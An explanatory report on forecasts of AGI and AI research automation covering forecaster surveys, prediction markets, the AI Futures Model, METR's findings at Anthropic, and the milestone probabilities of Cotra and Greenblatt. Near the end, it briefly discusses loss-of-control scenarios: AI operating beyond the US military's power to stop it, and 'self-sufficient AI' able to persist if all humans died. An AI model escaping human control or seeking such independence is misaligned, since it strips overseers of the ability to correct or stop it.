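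Forecasters also disagree about what would follow AGI. In February 2026, 66 forecasters expected that about four years after AGI, world output would for the first time be 25 percent higher than in any previous year. In July, 35 forecasters put world growth five years after AGI at 7.4 percent. Both could be right if the boom were very short, but the two groups more likely hold different views. For explosive growth, unlike for AGI, whether the forecast reaches ten percent can depend on which group is asked.

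### Legg's and Hassabis's definitions

Founders of AI laboratories often use their own definitions of AGI when they forecast its arrival. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 he put the probability of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent.

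If full AGI follows minimal AGI within six years, a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028 implies at least a 65 percent chance of full AGI by the end of 2033. If Legg were only 80 percent sure of the six-year limit, the minimum would be 52 percent. He gave the lag in the earlier interview, so he may have revised it since.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, reserves the term AGI for something close to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. That is at least a few months before full AGI could arrive on Legg's schedule if minimal AGI came at the end of 2027. Earlier in the year Hassabis had said three to five years, though outlets differ on the exact figures. He gave no probability, but someone who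 expects an event by 2029 presumably thinks it more likely than not by then, which is enough to put the chance by 2035 far above ten percent.

Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Because the training data would not contain the theory, the system could not succeed by remembering it. This makes the test better than an exam at detecting original thought.

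As a definition of AGI, however, the test has both of the faults described above. Almost no human physicist could pass it, so a system might match nearly everyone at nearly everything and still fail. A system that is extraordinarily good at mathematical physics might also pass while being poor at much else. The test is awkward to run because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what developers normally use, and a system might fail only because it had too little to learn from. A single page of later physics in the training data could invalidate a success. A forecast based on this test would probably give a later date than Hassabis's own, because a laboratory would have to build a special model just to take it.

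### Betting on a scored definition

The ten-ability score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5 reached 57 percent, involves no model car or Atari game. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* turned this into a market, with a slightly lower bar than the 100 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues require. In December 2025, traders gave these chances that a released system would have scored above 95 percent:

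| By | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 19% | 30% | 44% | 60% | 70% |

The lower threshold still rules out a serious weakness, because a system with perfect scores on nine abilities would need more than half marks on the tenth. A successor to GPT-5 would therefore have to make real progress on long-term memory storage.

The Manifold market's 70 percent probability by 2035 is close to the Metaculus figure for general AI, although the tests have little in common. Metaculus forecasters have to consider robotics, while Manifold's traders have to consider memory. Both sites attract many of the same kind of people, so the agreement is only weak evidence that either number is right. Manifold's traders also put the probability by 2027 at ten percent, so "at least ten percent by 2035" would be a very cautious summary of what they believe.

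### Whether AGI already exists

Some people think forecasting AGI is pointless because they believe it has already arrived. Cowen and the *Nature* article that Ord mentions are examples, and two executives made the same claim in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, without giving a definition or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there".

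The best evidence for forecasts of AGI defined by tests is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without written instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent under standard conditions, in which the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. When the software also preserved Astra's reasoning between steps, the score rose to 99.9 percent, according to AGI Society. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Learning new tasks this efficiently is much closer to what people mean by general intelligence than passing an exam is.

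The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 percent also shows why resolution criteria need to specify the set-up as well as the score. If the threshold were 90 percent, the same model would pass or fail depending on the software around it.

ARC Prize itself cautions against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling the system impressive but expecting many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He thinks it will do best where answers are easy to verify. Astra's other results partly support his view. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on a test of computer use and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

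AGI Society adds that achievements spread across several systems don't make any one of them general. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. Metaculus requires a single system, so the two models' achievements can't be combined.

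Brockman may not have meant that Astra had passed any test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads his phrase "the AGI era" as a claim about history and compares it to the smartphone era, which began with a phone that lacked most of today's features. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI", partly because nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter. Legg also thinks it is premature to declare success, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, even though his minimal AGI sets a lower bar than Hassabis's definition. According to the institute's launch essay, which defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but those gaps should close soon.

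In Huang's view, the probability of AGI by 2035 is 100 percent, so saying that it is at least ten percent adds no information. He and his critics could settle their disagreement only by agreeing on a test beforehand. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a test made up of ten very different tasks, and would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

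## Models and measurements of the automation of AI research

A list of tests can date only one event, the first time a system passes. A model of AI development can date several milestones from a single trend, because it calculates how reaching one stage would speed up work towards the next. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one called the AI Futures Model. Four of its milestones matter here:

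- the Automated Coder (AC), an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
- the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both;
- top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
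- artificial superintelligence (ASI), whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

AC and SAR are stages in the automation of AI research, while TED-AI is a demanding form of AGI. The model leaves out the wider economy, so it gives no dates for TAI or explosive growth.

### From coding to superintelligence

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The authors estimate how much effective compute an AC would need and project when the leading company will have it.

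Once a company has an AC, writing code no longer holds its research back, but research is still limited by computing power for experiments and by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI's taste improves as its general ability grows, and SAR arrives when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. AI then improves itself without human help. Progress keeps accelerating only if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

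The time between AC and ASI depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. Daniel Kokotajlo set this parameter at 3.0 and his co-author Eli Lifland set it at 2.1. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland reported that putting his value into Kokotajlo's version increased the time between AC and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. The extra nine months hardly affect a forecast for 2035 if AC arrives in 2028, but if AC arrives in mid-2034, they delay ASI from mid-2035 to early 2036, past the deadline.

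### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The model originally used only task length, as measured by METR's task horizons, to estimate when AC would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two weaknesses of that method: nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its engineers, and people disagree about whether the horizon is growing faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years of human work to one year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he changed it because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

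In August 2026 the authors added a second method, based on revenue. They relate the leading developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend that curve and guess how much a company would earn when it reached AC. But revenue can also rise for other reasons, such as wider profit margins or a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

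The third method, which the authors trust most, uses the coding speed-up, or how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The speed-up is harder to measure than task length, but they find it easier to estimate the value that would correspond to AC.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

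A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update makes the more basic objection that a speed-up multiplies the work of human engineers, so it produces nothing when there are no engineers. One reply is that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair guide to how close AI is to doing the whole job. That holds if the last parts of the job resemble the earlier ones. If they include deciding what the software should do, engineers could become 50 times faster and still be indispensable.

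### A worked example

The simplest version of the speed-up method needs three numbers. Let u be the speed-up, so that u − 1 measures what AI adds. If u − 1 doubles every D months, then

months until AC = D × log₂[(u at AC − 1) / (u now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and AC at a speed-up of 20x. The doubling time applies to u − 1, where u is the speed-up, so u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

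Each input is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up today, because a METR study found speed-ups between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April 2026. The full AI Futures Model puts AC at 32x instead of 20x. The table varies one input at a time.

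| Inputs | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| AC requires 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Speed-up is already 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up is only 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 4.2 | March 2030 |

None of these changes comes close to moving AC past 2035. With Kokotajlo's other medians, the doubling time would have to exceed 26 months for AC to arrive that late, more than five times his estimate. A sceptic therefore has more to gain from questioning the assumption of steady exponential growth, or the assumption that a large enough speed-up amounts to an AC, than from disputing the inputs.

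The doubling time is based largely on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If those reports are accurate, the doubling time is about two months. The authors lengthen it to about 3.5 months because the newer model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again out of deference to colleagues. Staff exaggeration of AI's contribution would make the estimate too short only if it has grown, because exaggerating by a constant factor doesn't change the doubling time.

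### The authors' forecasts

The full model lets the speed-up grow faster as AI automates more of the work. Each author then adjusts the result for whatever the model might miss. Their forecasts for AC in August 2026 were as follows.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | above 90% |
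| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 70% |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | just over 80% |

Halstead's figure is close to one he published. The model gave him a 70 percent chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Lifland's 70 percent is an estimate from a lognormal curve fitted to his median and 90 percent dates. The same method gives Halstead 76 percent by January 2035, slightly below his own 80 percent, so the estimate for Lifland may also be a little low.

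Between the model's release in December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to November 2027, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to January 2030. Even the original medians imply at least a 50 percent chance by 2035, so both forecasts stayed well above the ten percent threshold throughout.

A reader quoted Kokotajlo's forecast page as giving TED-AI a median of November 2028 and a 23 percent chance by the end of 2027. The same reader asked why Kokotajlo's median for SAR was a month later, since an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything should also be able to do AI research. The words "virtually all" in TED-AI's description leave some room for an exception, and a month makes no difference to a forecast for 2035. Still, the milestones do not follow one another as strictly as their descriptions suggest.

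Halstead's adjustments set a rough lower limit on his own probability of TED-AI. The model ignores the automation of chip design and manufacturing, which would shorten the wait after AC. To allow for this, he capped the wait from AC to TED-AI, giving equal chances to caps of two, five and ten years and to no cap at all. With the two-year cap, an AC by the end of 2033 guarantees TED-AI by the end of 2035. With the five-year cap, AC has to arrive by the end of 2030. Straight lines between his published figures give AC a 76 percent chance by the end of 2033 and 64 percent by the end of 2030, so these two caps alone contribute

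0.25 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.35

His probability of TED-AI by the end of 2035 is therefore at least about 35 percent, and presumably much higher, because that figure excludes every simulation in which TED-AI arrives without the help of a cap.

### "As fast as technically feasible"

Since August 2026, all these forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention. Lifland and colleagues admit that they were unclear about this before. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the group had explicitly assumed there would be none.

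The condition makes the probabilities higher than unconditional ones, because a deliberate slowdown can delay a milestone but can hardly bring it forward. Suppose a forecaster accepts Halstead's 80 percent for AC but sees a 40 percent chance of a slowdown that would halve it. Her unconditional probability is

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.64

Quoting the 80 percent without its condition would overstate her forecast by 16 points, but it would not change her answer on whether the probability is at least ten percent. Her forecast would fall below ten percent only if a slowdown that made AC impossible before the deadline had a probability above 87.5 percent. For TED-AI, starting from Halstead's lower limit of 35 percent, a slowdown that ruled it out would need a probability above about 71 percent.

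The authors hope that the condition fails. In November 2026 they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If both happen, a late AC would not count against their forecasts.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, presents Thomas Kwa's alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. One parameter in the AI Futures Model sets whether each doubling of the task horizon is harder or easier than the last. Kwa found that changing it alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049, from well before the 2035 deadline to long after it, though a median of 2049 could still leave more than a ten percent chance of AC by 2035. Kwa's model does not use task length, and the AI Futures Project's newer methods rely on it less.

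Kwa's main quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It rises with effective compute, E:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. People do the tasks AI cannot and are the bottleneck, so automating a fraction f of the tasks makes their work go 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. The speedup is a factor of 2 at 50 percent automation and 100 at 99 percent.

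Under this formula, two forecasters who agree on how AI will progress could still give dates for "automated AI research" that are several years apart if they use different thresholds. If v is one third, which is within Kwa's range, going from 90 to 99 percent automation takes about 1,300 times as much effective compute. Kwa's early 2026 growth rates are 2.6-fold a year for computing power and fivefold for software efficiency, or 13-fold combined. At those rates the step would take nearly three years, though somewhat less in practice because automation speeds up research along the way. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about as long again.

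Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032, so his model gives it more than a 50 percent chance by the end of 2035. He spent about 15 hours on the project and does not put much weight on the exact date, but he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

But 99 percent automation is not AC or SAR. In Kwa's model, AI never reaches 100 percent automation, and nothing can substitute for the people who do the rest. Taken literally, the model implies that removing them would stop the research, so no company in it would choose to. Kwa made this assumption to avoid overstating the speed of progress, and he still treats the results as a guide to AC and SAR.

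He also describes the 2035 outcome as "clearly transformative AI". In most of his simulations, research output that year is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. TAI in Karnofsky's short sense would require changes outside the laboratories, which the model does not cover.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Both models require an estimate of how much of the work AI does today. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Infobae, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

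Neither figure means that AI research is now automated, because Claude led its share of the work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models also supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Even if Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and alone, Kwa's formula gives a speed-up of only 1 / 0.74, about 1.35, because people would still have to do the other 74 percent. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, which the 26 percent does not measure, so the true speed-up may be higher.

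The code share is an even less direct measure of the milestone. AC depends on whether the company would give up its engineers, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If code volume measured speed, Anthropic would be well past the 20x speedup that Kokotajlo associates with AC. Either much of the extra code must be worth less than what engineers used to write by hand, or something other than writing code must limit how fast they work.

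A finished piece of research by an AI would be a clearer sign of automation. One of the researchers interviewed in 2026, for example, wanted to see an AI produce a new post-training method.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Staff from METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4x when they included other companies' models.

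METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had passed its early-warning threshold by July. AI can meet these thresholds long before AC, since it can double the pace of research while people are still essential to the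 work.

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, or roughly 80 percent of a doubling when speed-ups multiply (2^0.8). In August, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The authors now all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. These forecasts replace those in the table above and imply at least a 35 percent chance of TED-AI by 2035, under the same kind of condition.

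They used several methods to date SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its R&D tasks | late 2027 |
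| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust because it comes from filtering the simulations, which discards runs that don't match METR's result but keeps the model's structure. The model gave that result a very low probability, so the structure itself may be wrong. The paper investigates the cause but reaches no firm conclusion. The other methods don't depend on the full model, but most extend short trends from a single company.

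The choice of measure also affects whether progress looks fast or slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure later revised to 75 percent. In November, they judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

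An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing improvement that might follow once AI does its own research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a company with a SAR to reach TED-AI or superintelligence quickly, because it can use the SAR to build better systems. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 percent and worries that some people are treating that timeline as the default.

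In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the step from SAR to TED-AI. A company can test a new training method on its own computers, but to improve its AI at medicine or management, it may need data that is available only from the outside world and could take years to collect. METR's findings are about progress in AI research, so they are not evidence that this step will be easy.

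He also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster pace, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold. If that happened at Anthropic, AI accounts for less than 80 percent of the speedup, and extrapolations that start from a 1.7-fold effect start too high.

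Speed-ups reported by staff are another weak point. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees used emoji reactions to indicate how much faster the latest model made them, and the result reached 12x in October 2026. METR (2026) had given one of Anthropic's earlier staff surveys little weight, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Tadepalli tests such figures by their implications. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98 percent of its researchers rather than its best models.

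That comparison is very close to the definition of AC, with researchers in place of engineers, and OpenAI has asked its staff a version of it. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. This question is harder to answer carelessly than a poll about multiples. Tadepalli converts the answer into a speed-up of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 10 to 12 percent faster. His estimate is probably too low, because the question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Even so, 40 percent is far below the 100 percent needed to replace the whole staff.

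Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind, which many observers had dismissed, caught up with public models from OpenAI and Anthropic with its newest models, even though its internal models were supposedly weaker. Catching up should have been difficult if AI's help with research already decided which company leads. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the gap between the companies' unreleased models could still be large.

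These doubts lower the probability of TED-AI by 2035 much more than that of AC. Limits on experimental compute and inflated survey estimates could delay AC by a few years, but in the simple model AC still arrives by 2030 even when today's speed-up is set to its lowest plausible value. The need for outside data could delay TED-AI for much longer. Someone who accepts Halstead's 80 percent probability of AC by 2035 can still put TED-AI below 10 percent, but only if they think TED-AI has less than a one in eight chance of following AC by 2035.

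## Individual forecasters who date several milestones

When one person dates several milestones, differences between groups of forecasters can't explain the gaps between the dates. Few people have published enough dates to compare. The fullest sets come from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has given fewer figures and is far more sceptical.

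### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, measures how automated a sector is by what would happen if all the people in it stopped working. Today, output in every major sector, including farming, would fall to zero. Farmers would also probably lose well over 90 percent of their yields if they gave up their machines. The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines can add up to more than 100 percent because each depends on the other.

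Let h be the share of a sector's output, or of its rate of progress, that disappears without people, and m the share that disappears without AI.

| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | h < 100% | AI can make some progress alone, however slowly |
| Parity | m > h | Losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people |
| Cotra's "full automation" | h < 25% | People still help, but not much |
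| Greenblatt's "full automation" | h ≈ 5% | People hardly matter |
| Supremacy | h < 0 | Output would rise if the people left |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only uses up resources. People probably won't notice when AI reaches adequacy in AI research, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

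AI research could reach parity while people were still very important to it. If AI speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, as the AI Futures Project calculated from METR's findings, then losing the AI would cut the pace by about 41 percent (1 − 1/1.7). For parity, AI working alone would have to sustain more than 59 percent of the current pace. The requirement may be somewhat lower, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and people who lost their AI now might progress more slowly than they did before they had it.

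### Cotra's dates and probabilities

Cotra applies the three thresholds to each of two sectors, giving six milestones. The sectors are AI research and AI production (including chips, the factories that make them, those factories' suppliers, and power plants). She expects these two sectors to set the pace for all the others.

Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives. In April 2026, for example, she expected research adequacy within a couple of years, and Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives her medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. That puts the three milestones roughly two, four and six years away. The four-year gap between the first and last would hardly matter to someone whose median was 50 years away.

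She expects production to follow research quickly. At research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands, and she thinks this would lead to research supremacy within another year. According to the full post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the resulting systems could probably learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Tadepalli's objection about the need for outside data applies here too.

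In January 2026 Cotra also gave probabilities for four extreme events by the end of the year, again on Planned Obsolescence.

| Event by the end of 2026 | What would count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research | The leading company could dismiss its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25 percent | 10% |
| TED-AI | One system outperforms the world's leading expert in any field, at similar cost and speed | 5% |
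| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and their machinery could survive and multiply if every human died | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and even the US military could not stop them | 0.5% |

She gave only the first event a probability as high as ten percent. Her main route to TED-AI was automated research by the middle of the year followed by a rapid intelligence explosion, and her main route to self-sufficient AI was a system close to TED-AI. If those were the only routes, her figures would imply that each of these two milestones had a one in two chance of following the previous one before the year ended. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, none of the four events appears to have happened, which was the most likely outcome according to her figures.

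The choice of milestone changes her probabilities much less when the deadline is later. She considered automated research four times as likely as self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026. She gives self-sufficient AI a more than 50 percent chance by early 2036, so even a 100 percent chance of automated research by then would be less than twice as high.

Cotra's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. For 2025, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she was asked about but underestimated the combined annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting about $17 billion when the figure was $30.5 billion. She then expected METR's longest measured task horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, to reach 24 hours by December 2026. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she abandoned that forecast and guessed that the figure would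 exceed 100 hours.

Her April dates are probably out of date as well. In November Cotra wrote that METR's findings at Anthropic naively point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. She worked backwards from the doubled pace of progress to how much AI must be helping each researcher:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
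- Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in results, or about four to nine times.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the new pace may now take about ten times the labour.

The result is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. It depends on AI having caused nearly all of the acceleration, and it falls quickly if AI caused less of it. If AI made algorithms improve only 1.5 times as fast, the same rule would give about 2.3 times the labour before the allowance for harder ideas.

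### Greenblatt's table

Greenblatt borrowed the idea of parity from Cotra for the forecasts he published with Redwood Research in spring 2026. His version compares removing the people with reverting to the AI of 2020, rather than with giving up AI altogether. He applied it to AI research at the leading company and to a second milestone he calls the AI stack and conflict. This second milestone covers all the work of maintaining and improving AI's physical base and winning wars, from mining and construction to strategy and logistics, and it requires fully autonomous manufacturing. He also dated AC and TED-AI so that readers could compare his views with the AI Futures Project's.

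*AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an AI-written summary of the post, reproduces these probabilities from his table:

| Milestone | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 11% | 27% | 39% |
| AI research parity | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| TED-AI | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| AI stack and conflict parity | 3% | 9% | 17% |

The summary is not fully reliable. Its medians for research parity (early 2031) and for AI stack and conflict parity (late 2034) match Greenblatt's own text, as does the 30 percent figure. But it lists his TED-AI median as mid-2032, while he places it around 3.5 years after his research parity median, which would be the second half of 2034. It also lists his AC median as mid-2031, later than research parity, although AC is the more likely of the two in every year shown. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's spring update, Greenblatt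 said he expected AC sooner than Lifland, whose median was then mid-2030.

The yearly probabilities are more credible than those two medians because they match comments from readers who saw the original table. One reader asked why AC was more likely than research parity in every year. The likely reason is that AC requires parity only in coding, while research also requires good judgement about which experiments to run, and Greenblatt thinks AI is improving more slowly at that.

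If the figures for 2027 are right, Greenblatt's forecasts for that date fall on both sides of the ten percent threshold, with 19 percent for research parity and 9 percent for AI stack and conflict parity. The two forecasts are consistent, since the second milestone needs robots and factories that the first does not. But 9 percent is barely below the threshold, and rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 percent would raise it to 10. Greenblatt thinks his exact figures are only very slightly better than figures rounded this way would be, and he describes his views as unstable, having moved towards later dates in the week before he published.

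With linear interpolation between the yearly figures, AC reaches ten percent by the end of 2026, research parity in spring 2027, TED-AI in autumn 2027, and AI stack and conflict parity in early 2028. These dates span about fifteen months, while the medians span more than four years. Greenblatt expects an early breakthrough in AI research to bring the other milestones soon afterwards, so the first ten percent consists mostly of futures in which all the milestones arrive quickly.

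The same belief affects the order of the last two milestones. A reader asked Redwood Research why TED-AI was more likely than AI stack and conflict parity in the early years but less likely later. Greenblatt replied that TED-AI requires much more capable AI, while parity requires many more robots. If progress is fast, AI becomes that capable before anyone has built the robots. If progress is slow, industry has time to build them, and AI within the normal human range could be good enough to run them. Neither milestone requires the other, so a forecaster can consistently rate either one as more likely.

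### Greenblatt on "powerful AI"

Greenblatt had earlier shown how much a deadline matters when the milestone stays roughly the same. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into three abilities that observers could check:

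- automating AI research fully, or virtually fully, at a pace at least comparable to what people achieve;
- automating nearly all the remote scientific work of most individual companies or laboratories, in most fields;
- automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all at once, because there might not be enough computing power.

In late 2025 he gave powerful AI about a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027, but he thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not by late 2035. He would look like a sceptic if only the first forecast were quoted.

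To explain his doubts, he wrote out a schedule that would lead to powerful AI by March 2027. Research engineers would have to work 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September, and AI would fully automate their work by December. Anthropic's staff have since reported larger speed-ups than the schedule required, though such reports are weak evidence. The speed-ups were supposed to be signs of approaching automation, but they seem to have arrived without the full automation scheduled for December.

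By spring 2026, Greenblatt had nonetheless almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to a little under 30 percent.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because she thinks it is too easy to water down. On Planned Obsolescence, she proposed counting down to self-sufficient AI instead. A self-sufficient AI population could maintain its chips, power supply and robots, and keep making copies of itself indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. It would eventually have to mine quartz, make chips from it and find new sources of energy. She chose this milestone partly because AI that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy itself.

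Whether AI counts as self-sufficient depends on its deployment as well as its ability. AI might be capable of running a power plant, but if people still ran all the plants, it might not be able to take over their operation in time. Cotra doubts that this would delay the milestone by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers have strong reasons to automate and face fewer rules than most industries. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably will within ten, by about early 2036.

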